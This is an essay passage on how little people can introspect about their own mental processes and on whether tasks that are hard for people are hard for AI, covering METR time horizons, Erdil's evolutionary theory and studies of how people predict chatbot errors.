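People might have worked out what they cared about by looking back at their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so they could infer a good deal from the choices, but the people who made them knew more. Direct introspection is the most natural explanation, although those people may also have known other things about themselves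 that the observers did not.

The task made introspection easy. Every feature had a label, the experimenters had told people to pay attention to how they chose, and about half the people in the studies of homes relied on a single feature. The correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those people. A person deciding which of two faces is more attractive has no list of labeled features. So the results are compatible with choice blindness if people can report the considerations they deliberately attended to but have to guess at the rest.

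### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that whatever a person is attending to is in short-term memory, and that people can report it accurately if they say it as they go. The mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from asking people about things they had never attended to, so they had to infer an answer instead of remembering one.

Someone who multiplies 24 by 6 aloud might say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two, six twos are twelve, and two makes fourteen, so 144". This is a good record of the intermediate results, which pass through short-term memory one at a time. But it doesn't explain how the person retrieved the fact that six fours are twenty-four from memory. People can therefore report the steps of their reasoning without being able to report how they carried out each one.

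Ericsson and Simon added that when people repeat a task many times, they stop attending to the intermediate steps and have little or nothing left to report. This would explain why experts have so much trouble stating their rules, and it fits Feigenbaum's belief that they once knew the rules consciously. But it can't explain why nobody can report how they see, since no one learned to see by following rules.

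Simon had already used such reports to build a program. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell recorded students talking as they turned one logical formula into another using a fixed list of permitted changes. They found a pattern in the transcripts and turned it into the General Problem Solver, a program they had started with the programmer Cliff Shaw. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked a difference and looked for an action that would reduce it. If something prevented the action, removing the obstacle became a new goal.

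Newell and Simon illustrated the method with an everyday problem. A father wants to get his son to nursery school, and the difference between the current situation and the goal is distance. A car reduces distance, but his won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so his next goal is to contact the shop.

When they compared the program's steps with a student's transcript, many matched, but not all. At one point, for example, the student regretted an earlier step and went back to it, and the program had no corresponding step. The program did solve real problems, using a method they had found partly by listening to people think aloud, which would be very surprising if people just made up such reports.

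The program, like the transcripts, began after the formula had been read. The student had to recognise marks on a page as symbols, while the program received the formula already in code. Newell and Simon also gave it a table that matched each kind of difference with the actions that might reduce it. The father knows without apparent thought that a car is relevant to distance and the colour of his coat is not, so he would be unlikely to mention this when thinking aloud. A short table is enough for logic puzzles, but a robot that stacks real blocks needs the knowledge that the transcripts left out.

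### Feeling that one understands

If people lacked access to how their minds work and knew it, they would be cautious about judging how hard a mental task is for a machine. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found evidence that people are not cautious in this way, at least about machines.

Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. People then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how to pick the lock, and gave a third rating. The average rating began near the middle of the scale, fell after the explanation and fell again after the question. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory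 depth.

General overconfidence doesn't fully explain the illusion, because people's ratings of their own knowledge hardly changed when they had to describe a procedure, such as baking cookies, or retell the plot of a film, and changed only a little for facts such as the capitals of countries. The illusion was larger for devices with many visible parts. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people mistake what they can see while looking at a device for what they know about it.

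Rozenblit and Keil did not ask people how well they understood their own eyesight, so applying their finding to the mind takes some care. People can see some of the parts of a lock, but they are not aware of any of the process by which they recognise a cat. They may not realise there is anything to understand, rather than overestimate how well they understand it. The illusion is more likely to affect activities like planning a trip, where people are aware of some of the steps and may mistake these for the whole process.

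### Ten bits a second

Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, which suggests that little of the brain's activity reaches a person's decisions. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. With five characters to a word, that is ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. So the typist handles

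2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, and that ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of them. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it includes which key the typist presses but not slight differences in how hard.

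Other activities give similar rates. A champion who inspected a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second, and the record for memorising binary digits corresponds to about 5. Reading, speaking and recognising objects are faster, at roughly 30 to 50, so "about 10" is a rough figure.

Far more information comes in through the senses. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has about 6 million of them:

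6,000,000 × 270 ≈ 1.6 billion bits a second.

That is over a hundred million times the rate at which the typist uses information. If either figure were off by a factor of ten, the ratio would still be over ten million.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate. He later published the objection with Andrew Pruszynski in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). But Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, so the two sides disagree more about what to count as behaviour than about the brain. His objection widens the gap between what the brain does and what people notice of it, because the processing that keeps a person upright is also hidden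 from them.

Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain might store much more than people consciously notice. They discuss experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual systems adapted. Kittens normally see edges at every angle across 180 degrees, but these saw a range of about 40. To record this change, the brain needs only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about two bits. The example shows that a lot of exposure can teach very little, but it concerns one simple fact about the surroundings, so it doesn't rule out that the brain unconsciously learns richer things, such as how objects look from different sides.

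This matters for LeCun's argument that children learn mostly by seeing. Over the 16,000 hours that a child is awake before the age of four, 10 bits a second would add up to

16,000 × 3,600 × 10 = 576 million bits, or 72 megabytes,

which is about 14 million times less than LeCun's figure for what reaches the visual cortex. But this number doesn't measure what a child knows either, because it assumes that children learn only at the rate at which adults can deliberately memorise things.

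### Whether there are hidden thoughts

In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), the psychologist Nick Chater accepts that the brain does a huge amount of unconscious processing but argues that there are no unconscious thoughts. He rejects the tempting idea that the hidden part of the mind contains more beliefs, motives and chains of reasoning. In his view, the brain works on one problem at a time, and people are conscious of the interpretation it reaches but never of how it got there. When people explain themselves, he says, they make up the explanation on the spot, much as a novelist makes up a character's motives.

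Much of Chater's evidence concerns how little people have in mind at any moment. Someone who imagines a tiger may feel that the picture is complete, but usually can't say which way the stripes run on its legs. In some reading experiments, a computer tracks the reader's eyes and shows real text only in a small window around where they are looking. The rest of the page is filled with x's, yet readers think the whole page is ordinary text. Chater also draws on choice blindness experiments. People who can defend the face they rejected as well as the one they chose do not seem to be consulting a stored preference.

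Zheng and Meister give some independent support to the claim that people work on one problem at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although considering several at once would be a great advantage. Julio Kaplan, who added up numbers while playing fast chess, looks like an exception, but he may have been switching quickly between the two tasks.

People sometimes find a solution after they have stopped working on a problem, and this is often taken as evidence that part of the mind kept working on it. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, for example, described solving a problem as he stepped onto a bus. Chater replies that a break lets people drop an approach that was not working, so the solution comes quickly when they return to the problem. This explains the stories without any hidden reasoning, though it is hard to prove that none took place.

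The results on rented homes are harder for Chater to explain. A fixed set of weights predicted people's choices fairly well over 100 trials, and people could say what the weights were, so their reports don't look invented. Chater thinks people act consistently by following their own precedents, so he could answer that they settled on a rule in the first few trials and then stuck to it. But even then, they were reporting something true about how they had chosen.

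If Chater is right about specialists, the builders of expert systems were often looking for rules that did not exist, as the Dreyfus brothers believed. The specialists would have had only their past cases and a talent for producing explanations when an interviewer asked for one, so learning from examples would be the natural way to copy them. But the 55 rules that engineers got from one lung specialist show that explanations made up under questioning can still be accurate enough to use.

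### Hidden work and complicated work

Much of thinking is hidden from the thinker in perception, movement, memory and speech production, where people are aware of almost nothing but the result. In deliberate reasoning, they can report many of the steps but not how the brain carries out each one. How much people know about why they made a choice depends on what they were attending to, so the claim that they do not know is too strong. The argument about AI does not depend on hidden beliefs or hidden reasoning, and Chater gives good reasons to doubt that there is much of either.

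Mental work can be hidden without being complicated. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks because a nerve cell from the stretched muscle connects directly to one that makes the muscle contract. The patient can't observe this process, which is about as simple as anything the nervous system does. The shoppers' preference for the stockings on the right might have come from an equally simple rule that a programmer could write in a line or two: keep the best pair so far, and if the next one seems just as good, switch to it.

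The gap between a billion bits and ten doesn't measure how much work lies in between. A chess player with 30 legal moves needs about five bits to name one of them, whether they choose it at random or after half an hour's thought. Deep Blue's moves also took about five bits each, though the machine could examine some 200 million positions a second to find them. Zheng and Meister suggest why the brain needs so many neurons to process raw sensory signals, but they have no good explanation for why it needs so many to handle the few bits that remain.

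Minsky's and Moravec's claim that seeing and moving are complicated therefore depends on other evidence, mainly the trouble engineers had programming machines to do either and estimates of how much the retina and the brain compute. The experiments on introspection explain why that trouble surprised them.

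## Whether what is hard for people is hard for machines

Researchers can measure how hard a task is for people without relying on introspection, by counting their mistakes or timing them, and then check how often an AI system succeeds at the same task. Within a single field, AI systems tend to fail most often at the tasks that take people longest. But the correlation is weak, and it doesn't help much in comparing one field with another.

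### Timing people and testing machines

The best-known comparisons use the time a task takes people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed describing an AI system by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

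METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. An AI system then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks, and a computer checks the results. METR fits an S-shaped curve to these results, which gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, so each doubling counts the same, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

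Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and its curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a figure chosen only for illustration. If *d* is the number of doublings it takes to get from 60 minutes to the length of the task, then

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.6 × *d*)).

A 15-minute task is two halvings away, so *d* is −2 and the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.2), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings away, and the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Other lengths work in the same way:

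| Time a person needs | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

A system with a one-hour horizon isn't reliable on every task that takes a person less than an hour. This one succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less, and it still fails at about one in 35 of the tasks that a person finishes in a minute.

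The invented slope of 0.6 means that doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 1.8. This is close to what happens in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's AI agents complete tasks for its own researchers. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents succeeded in October 2026 at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The odds of success were therefore 46 to 54 for the shorter tasks and 35 to 65 for the longer ones, so doubling the length divided the odds by about 1.6. In March, when the success rates were 23% and 13%, it divided them by 2. The real decline may be steeper than these figures suggest, because researchers choose what to delegate and are more likely to hand over a long task if it suits an AI.

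Long tasks might defeat machines only because they have more steps. If a system has an 84% chance of getting through each quarter of an hour's work without a fatal mistake, its chance of getting through a whole hour is

0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 50%,

even though the fourth quarter is no harder than the first. METR leaves out the most obvious cases of this, since it would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But debugging a complex program also takes many steps, and each one is a chance to go wrong. Human time may therefore predict failure without measuring how hard any of the thinking is.

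### A fixed order and a moving limit

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached four minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes at the end of 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

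The interval was wide because METR was running out of tasks that the models couldn't do. To estimate the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the latest models could do most of its expanded task set, and by May it was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits The Information with the main figures, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This rate fits the earlier measurements. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about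 110 minutes in April 2025, and going from there to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. GPT-6 Astra came out 17 months later, so each doubling took a little under four months.

The increase from 30 seconds to 40 hours is 4,800-fold, though people did not get slower at these tasks. How long software tasks take people is a fair guide to the order in which AI will manage them, but not to when, because that depends on how fast the systems improve.

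### Tasks of equal length

Even within software, the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds about half the time, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so most of these outcomes depended on something other than length.

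OpenAI's figures suggest that agents' success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. Its agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Doubling a task's length lowered the agents' success rate by 11 percentage points in October, while the gap between the best and worst kinds of work was 54 points. Some of that gap could still be due to length, if the coding jobs were longer than the monitoring ones.

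The horizon also depends on whose time the researchers measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what AI can do in practice. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on METR tasks about four hours long. For real work inside AI companies, Naam estimates that the task length for 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

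These numbers use different units. METR times people who have never seen the project, and Naam accepts that a specialist who knows it could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes OpenAI's own researcher 16 minutes might take METR's contractor 160. This would explain most of the gap, and the rest probably comes from the messiness of real work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

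### Mistakes on easy tasks

If the same things were hard for machines and people, there should be some level of difficulty below which machines hardly ever fail. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a level in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They tested several families of language models on tasks such as adding numbers, unscrambling words and answering science questions, and compared the results with how hard people expected each item to be. The models failed more often on items that people considered hard, but even the largest models had no range of easy items that they could be relied on to answer without errors. The newer models also avoided fewer questions, and often gave a plausible wrong answer where an older model would have given no answer.

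Those models are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about today's models. The pattern still fits METR's curve, which approaches 100% for very short tasks without reaching it. Because tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for models, models make fewer mistakes on easy tasks, but they can still make too many for some jobs.

The researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019, designing them to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them in December 2024, using a great deal of computing. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set in March 2025, after at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. AI systems scored in single digits on the new set at first,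 but by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85%.

These puzzles show that a task can be easy for people and hard for a particular generation of machines. Their designers went looking for such tasks, and because of this selection effect the puzzles can't show how common those tasks are. The gap between people and machines on the second set closed in less than a year.

### Correlations from one task to the next

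A few studies have measured the correlation between human and machine performance, and their results disagree. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave people and nine language models the same exercises in understanding text, such as identifying the emotion in a message or ranking search results by relevance. Across 19 combinations of exercise and language, the correlation between people's scores and the language models' scores was 0.52. With only 19 data points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The exercises came from a test for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, but the correlation is for chatbots like GPT-5.

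Some of that correlation may come from bad answer keys. One message in the emotion exercise was from someone who felt like "a noob" when customers made dull jokes that the writer was supposed to find funny. A reader could reasonably call that sadness, anger or surprise, but only one label counted as correct. People matched the official labels 46% of the time. Where the key is arbitrary, people and chatbots will both score badly, so the exercise will look hard for both. The best embedding model matched 87% of the labels, but El Assadi and colleagues suspect that it had learned the labellers' habits rather than understood emotions better than people do.

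Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found no correlation between how hard questions were for people to mark and how hard they were for language models. Hardy combined 890 results from studies in which models marked short answers written by schoolchildren. Hardy measured human difficulty by how much human markers disagreed with each other about a question, and machine difficulty by how much the model disagreed with the human markers. The estimated effect of human difficulty on machine difficulty was 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to 0.28. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for the models. Models did worse on questions about reading than on questions about science, regardless of how easy people found them to mark.

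The 890 results all come from the same ten questions. Testing another model on those ten gives a better estimate of how hard each is for machines, but it doesn't add questions to compare. With only ten questions, the data are consistent with a moderate correlation in either direction between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) compared how eight people and 17 small language models rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on four qualities, for a total of 6,400 judgements. They calculated the rating expected from each judge, given how good the summary was and how strict the judge was. A judgement counted as hard if the actual ratings were far from the expected ones. People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which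 judgements were hard, with a correlation of 0.09. Using only the larger models and the expert human judges raised the first correlation to 0.69 but did not change the second.

Rating whether a summary was faithful to the article's facts was harder for models, while rating its coherence was harder for people. Checking facts means comparing every claim with the source, and small models may be bad at this. Random variation in the ratings would also pull the correlation towards zero, but it can't easily explain why the differences go in opposite directions for facts and coherence.

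The size of the correlation seems to depend on how researchers define "hard for people". It is clearest where they timed people or scored their answers, as METR and El Assadi and colleagues did. It is close to zero in the two studies that used disagreement between human judges. This may be because people disagree about a question when its wording or marking scheme is vague, which is a different problem from getting a sum wrong on a mathematics test like the one Dreyfuss and Raux used.

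In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell recorded the internal activity of 60 language models reading problems from a mathematics competition, then looked for a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that would predict how hard each problem was for human contestants. In the best model, the correlation between predicted and real difficulty was 0.88. The best result was 0.58 for a set of school problems whose difficulty was based on how often language models got them wrong. The two sets contain different problems, so this is not a clean comparison, but it does show that a model can hold good information about what people find hard without the same problems necessarily being hard for the model.

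### Skills that evolution has polished

These comparisons all cover one kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds, including self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew exponentially in those fields too, but their lengths differed widely, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a system's horizon is 40 hours in software and a thousand times shorter in another field, it would fail half the time at jobs in that field that take a person about two and a half minutes. Forecasters therefore need to know more than how long tasks take people to predict which fields AI will be able to handle first.

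Erdil's theory builds on Moravec's, which held that the older a skill was, the harder it would be to copy. Erdil objects that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people, and argues that age matters only if the skill has been under strong natural selection for all that time. An animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection for better communication was weak until human culture began to develop rapidly. Seeing and moving are old and vital to survival, while general reasoning is useful but too recent for selection to have improved it much.

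Strong selection also makes people alike, because useful variants spread to nearly everyone. Erdil notes that nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another. Since people judge a task by how far the best are ahead of the rest, the skills that selection has refined most look the easiest. Erdil's forecasting rule is that the bigger the gap between the typical person and the best after the same amount of training, the sooner AI should automate the task. A second factor is that a machine can learn from much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

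A reader of Erdil's essay objected that people think walking and talking are easy because they have forgotten spending years learning them, and that Olympic gymnasts are far better at moving than anyone else. Another reader replied that evolution did not select for gymnastics. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an untrained 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, so the champion is only four and a half times as fast. An ordinary chess player given four and a half times as long to think still could not beat a grandmaster.

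The marathon is a good illustration, but small differences between people can have other causes. Almost every adult in a rich country can read, although writing is only about five thousand years old, because schools spend years teaching it. Erdil tries to allow for this by comparing people with equal training, which is easier for chess than for walking, which everyone has practised all their life. He also says the rule doesn't always work and should be one signal among many.

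Erdil thinks human and machine difficulty are related because brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles. He would expect the same tasks to be hard for both if evolution had optimized every human skill equally.

### The prediction two years on

In December 2024 Erdil used the theory to predict which work AI would automate first. The list began with abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research, followed by software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and substantial parts of senior management. Erdil expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later because it demands dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also mostly work in person, but Erdil did not include them in this later group because their jobs don't need complex perception or movement.

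AI has advanced in mathematics at least as fast as he expected. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. By the autumn of 2026, AI had moved on to research and solved the Navier–Stokes prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

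Software development also fits the prediction. AI can now do tasks that take a person a working week, but OpenAI's result of 25% on one kind of coding shows that engineers still have work to do.

AI is further behind in AI research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. According to Naam, METR estimated that an internal index of capabilities at Anthropic had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI's help with research was probably the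 main reason. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. So AI is speeding up the research, though by how much is disputed, and people still supply most of the ideas.

Art and management are harder to score because there is no agreed test for a good novel or a well-run company. Erdil also expected people to keep the top jobs in management for social and legal reasons, so the lack of AI chief executives does not show that he was wrong.

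Robots still lag at work that needs dexterity. In January 2026, according to Narayanan, people were still waiting for robots that fold clothes and load dishwashers at home. Repairs are harder to automate than factory work, because a factory robot can be given known parts in a known place, while a plumber has to deal with whatever is under the sink.

The order is broadly the one Erdil predicted. AI has solved a famous problem in mathematics but cannot yet fix a tap. Driving fits the prediction least well, because it relies on perception and quick movements, yet Narayanan points out that self-driving cars are already on the roads and are much safer than human drivers. Driving was not easy to automate, since it took more than 15 years of public testing, but self-driving cars still arrived well before AI could do some of the office work on Erdil's early list.

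### Evolutionary age or data

Getting the order right does not prove the theory, because there is a simpler explanation that predicts much the same order. Perhaps AI masters first whatever has plenty of examples to learn from, or answers that a computer can check. Narayanan's explanation from feedback, which makes no reference to evolution, is of this kind. Mathematics and software have both the examples and the checks, and plumbing has neither. To separate the two explanations, one has to look at old skills with plenty of data and new skills without it:

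| | Many examples or automatic checks | Few examples, no automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| **Old skill** | Recognising objects in photographs | Repairing a pipe under a sink |
| **New skill** | Proving theorems, writing software | Designing a useful test for AI |

Machines became good at recognising objects soon after 2012, once researchers had large collections of labelled photographs and the processors needed to learn from them. This was more than a decade before machines could do research mathematics. On evolutionary grounds, object recognition should have been among the last skills machines acquired, because it is one of the oldest skills people have and nearly everyone is good at it.

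This comparison is a little unfair to Erdil, because a program that recognises cats only has to match an ordinary person, while one that solves a famous open problem has to outdo every mathematician who has tried it. Programs could already prove simple theorems in the 1950s. Still, Moravec's paradox was originally about vision, and vision came within reach of machines once the data was available, even though it is evolutionarily old and was strongly selected for.

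The bottom right of the table is worse for the evolutionary theory. Designing a test is a recent kind of work, and some people are much better at it than others, so by that theory AI should have mastered it early. In METR's November update, models tried to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is hard to apply where nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on METR's design tasks, where models a year earlier were clearly below it.

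In both rows, machines have done better at the task with more data or better checks. Together, the four examples suggest that data and checking matter more than age when the two lead to different predictions. But the examples are handpicked, and someone with a different theory could pick four others.

Erdil would partly agree, since his own account includes data. He thought the only obstacle to automating research was a shortage of good data, which developers could overcome by paying people to produce more or by generating it artificially. Evolution may also explain why machines need so much more data than people do, since a child inherits a brain that is already well suited to seeing. On that view, natural selection gave people a larger head start at some skills than at others, and how quickly a machine can catch up depends on data.

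People still disagree about whether an old skill is harder to automate than a new one when both have as much data and as good a way to check the results. Vision suggests that it may not be, at least for recognising objects. Dexterity would be a better test, because people have recorded so little of it for machines to learn from. Robots that practise packing boxes would produce that record themselves, and each attempt could be checked simply by whether the item ended up in the box.

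## How people predict what an AI system will get right

When people have to guess what an AI system can do, they rely on the assumption that what is hard for people is also hard for the system. Dreyfuss and Raux call this habit human projection and have measured how heavily people rely on it. The assumption predicts AI failures fairly well in some fields and almost not at all in others.

### Predicting a chatbot's test results

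The 414 mathematics problems in their study came from tests for fourth-graders, eighth-graders and high-school students. Adults who were tested on them got 67% right. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, but it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty for people, including the ones that nearly all the adults got right.

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and another 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen adult. Each participant tried ten problems, estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the adult had solved each one, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The instructions did not mention difficulty, and the people predicting ChatGPT heard nothing about human test-takers.

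Participants predicting a person lowered their estimate by 0.65 percentage points for each extra percentage point of adults who got the problem wrong. For ChatGPT they lowered it by 0.32 points. So if one adult in ten misses one problem and six in ten miss another, their estimates for ChatGPT would typically differ by

50 × 0.32 = 16 points,

when they should hardly have differed at all.

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was very close to its actual score, but they didn't have a good idea of which problems it would get wrong. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

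The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because many people pictured it as a person who is unusually good at mathematics. A very good student gets most of the hard problems right too, so the slope for such a student would also be gentle. Among the participants predicting a person, the most optimistic tenth had a slope of −0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT. The gentler slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people only half believe in the comparison with humans.

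ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so its score is no guide to what current models can do. The relevant finding is that people expected a pattern of errors that did not occur.

### What one answer seems to reveal

Dreyfuss and Raux explain the results with a model of how people judge each other:

1. Everyone has a single level of ability in a subject, and every problem has a single level of difficulty.
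2. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty.
3. Able people hardly ever fail easy problems, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability. Weak people rarely solve hard problems, so solving one is strong evidence of high ability.
4. People judge an AI system in the same way, and assume that the problems it finds difficult are the ones people find difficult.

Suppose a teacher thinks that a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that the two kinds of student solve problems at these rates (the numbers are invented):

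| | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy problem** | 98% | 80% |
| **Hard problem** | 70% | 20% |

If the student fails an easy problem, the chance that the student is weak rises from 50% to

20 ÷ (20 + 2) = 91%.

Failing a hard problem raises the chance that the student is weak only to 80 ÷ (80 + 30), or 73%. Solving a hard problem raises the chance that the student is strong to 78%, while solving an easy one raises it only to 55%.

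This reasoning works well for students but goes wrong with a system like ChatGPT 3.5. It failed a fifth of the problems whether they were easy or hard for people, so its failure on an easy problem was no more informative than its failure on a hard one.

The model also allows for partial projection. If λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone projects, then

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI.

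Someone with a λ of 1 goes entirely by what people find hard, and someone with a λ of 0 ignores it.

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one problem and let them revise their estimate of how it would do on another. Based on the average effect of difficulty, success on a very hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than success on a very easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered it by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. Both effects were in the predicted direction, though the one for failures was fairly small.

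### Choosing between a person and an AI

In theory, someone who fully projects the human pattern of ability onto an AI system will use it for everything or for nothing. A manager who sees it beat the staff at hard tasks will conclude that it is more capable than they are and must therefore beat them at easy tasks too. A manager who starts out pessimistic may never try it, and so never see evidence that would correct the mistake.

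Dreyfuss and Raux tested this by asking participants to assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and showing them after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the AI only the harder problems.

Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without human terms. Everyone then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Of the people who had worked with Morgan, 34% assigned it every problem and 55% chose the best policy. For the black box, the figures were 15% and 73%.

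These percentages come from groups of 59 and 58 people, so about 20 people over-used Morgan and 9 over-used the black box. Participants in an earlier, larger sample also over-used the black box less than Morgan, but they did not choose the best policy more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which problems people found harder, so Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level for the smaller sample.

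The mistake also lowered scores only slightly. On the final 20 problems, the best policy would yield 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for using only people. Giving the AI everything was still much better than avoiding it, and a loss of about one problem in 20 is hard to notice.

### An answer about baby food

The parenting website ParentData.org has a chatbot called Dewey, which compares a parent's question with a set of prepared questions and gives the answer to the closest match. People have checked all the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is to give good advice on the wrong subject. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which brand of baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily mistake the question for one about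 installing a car seat than for one about baby food.

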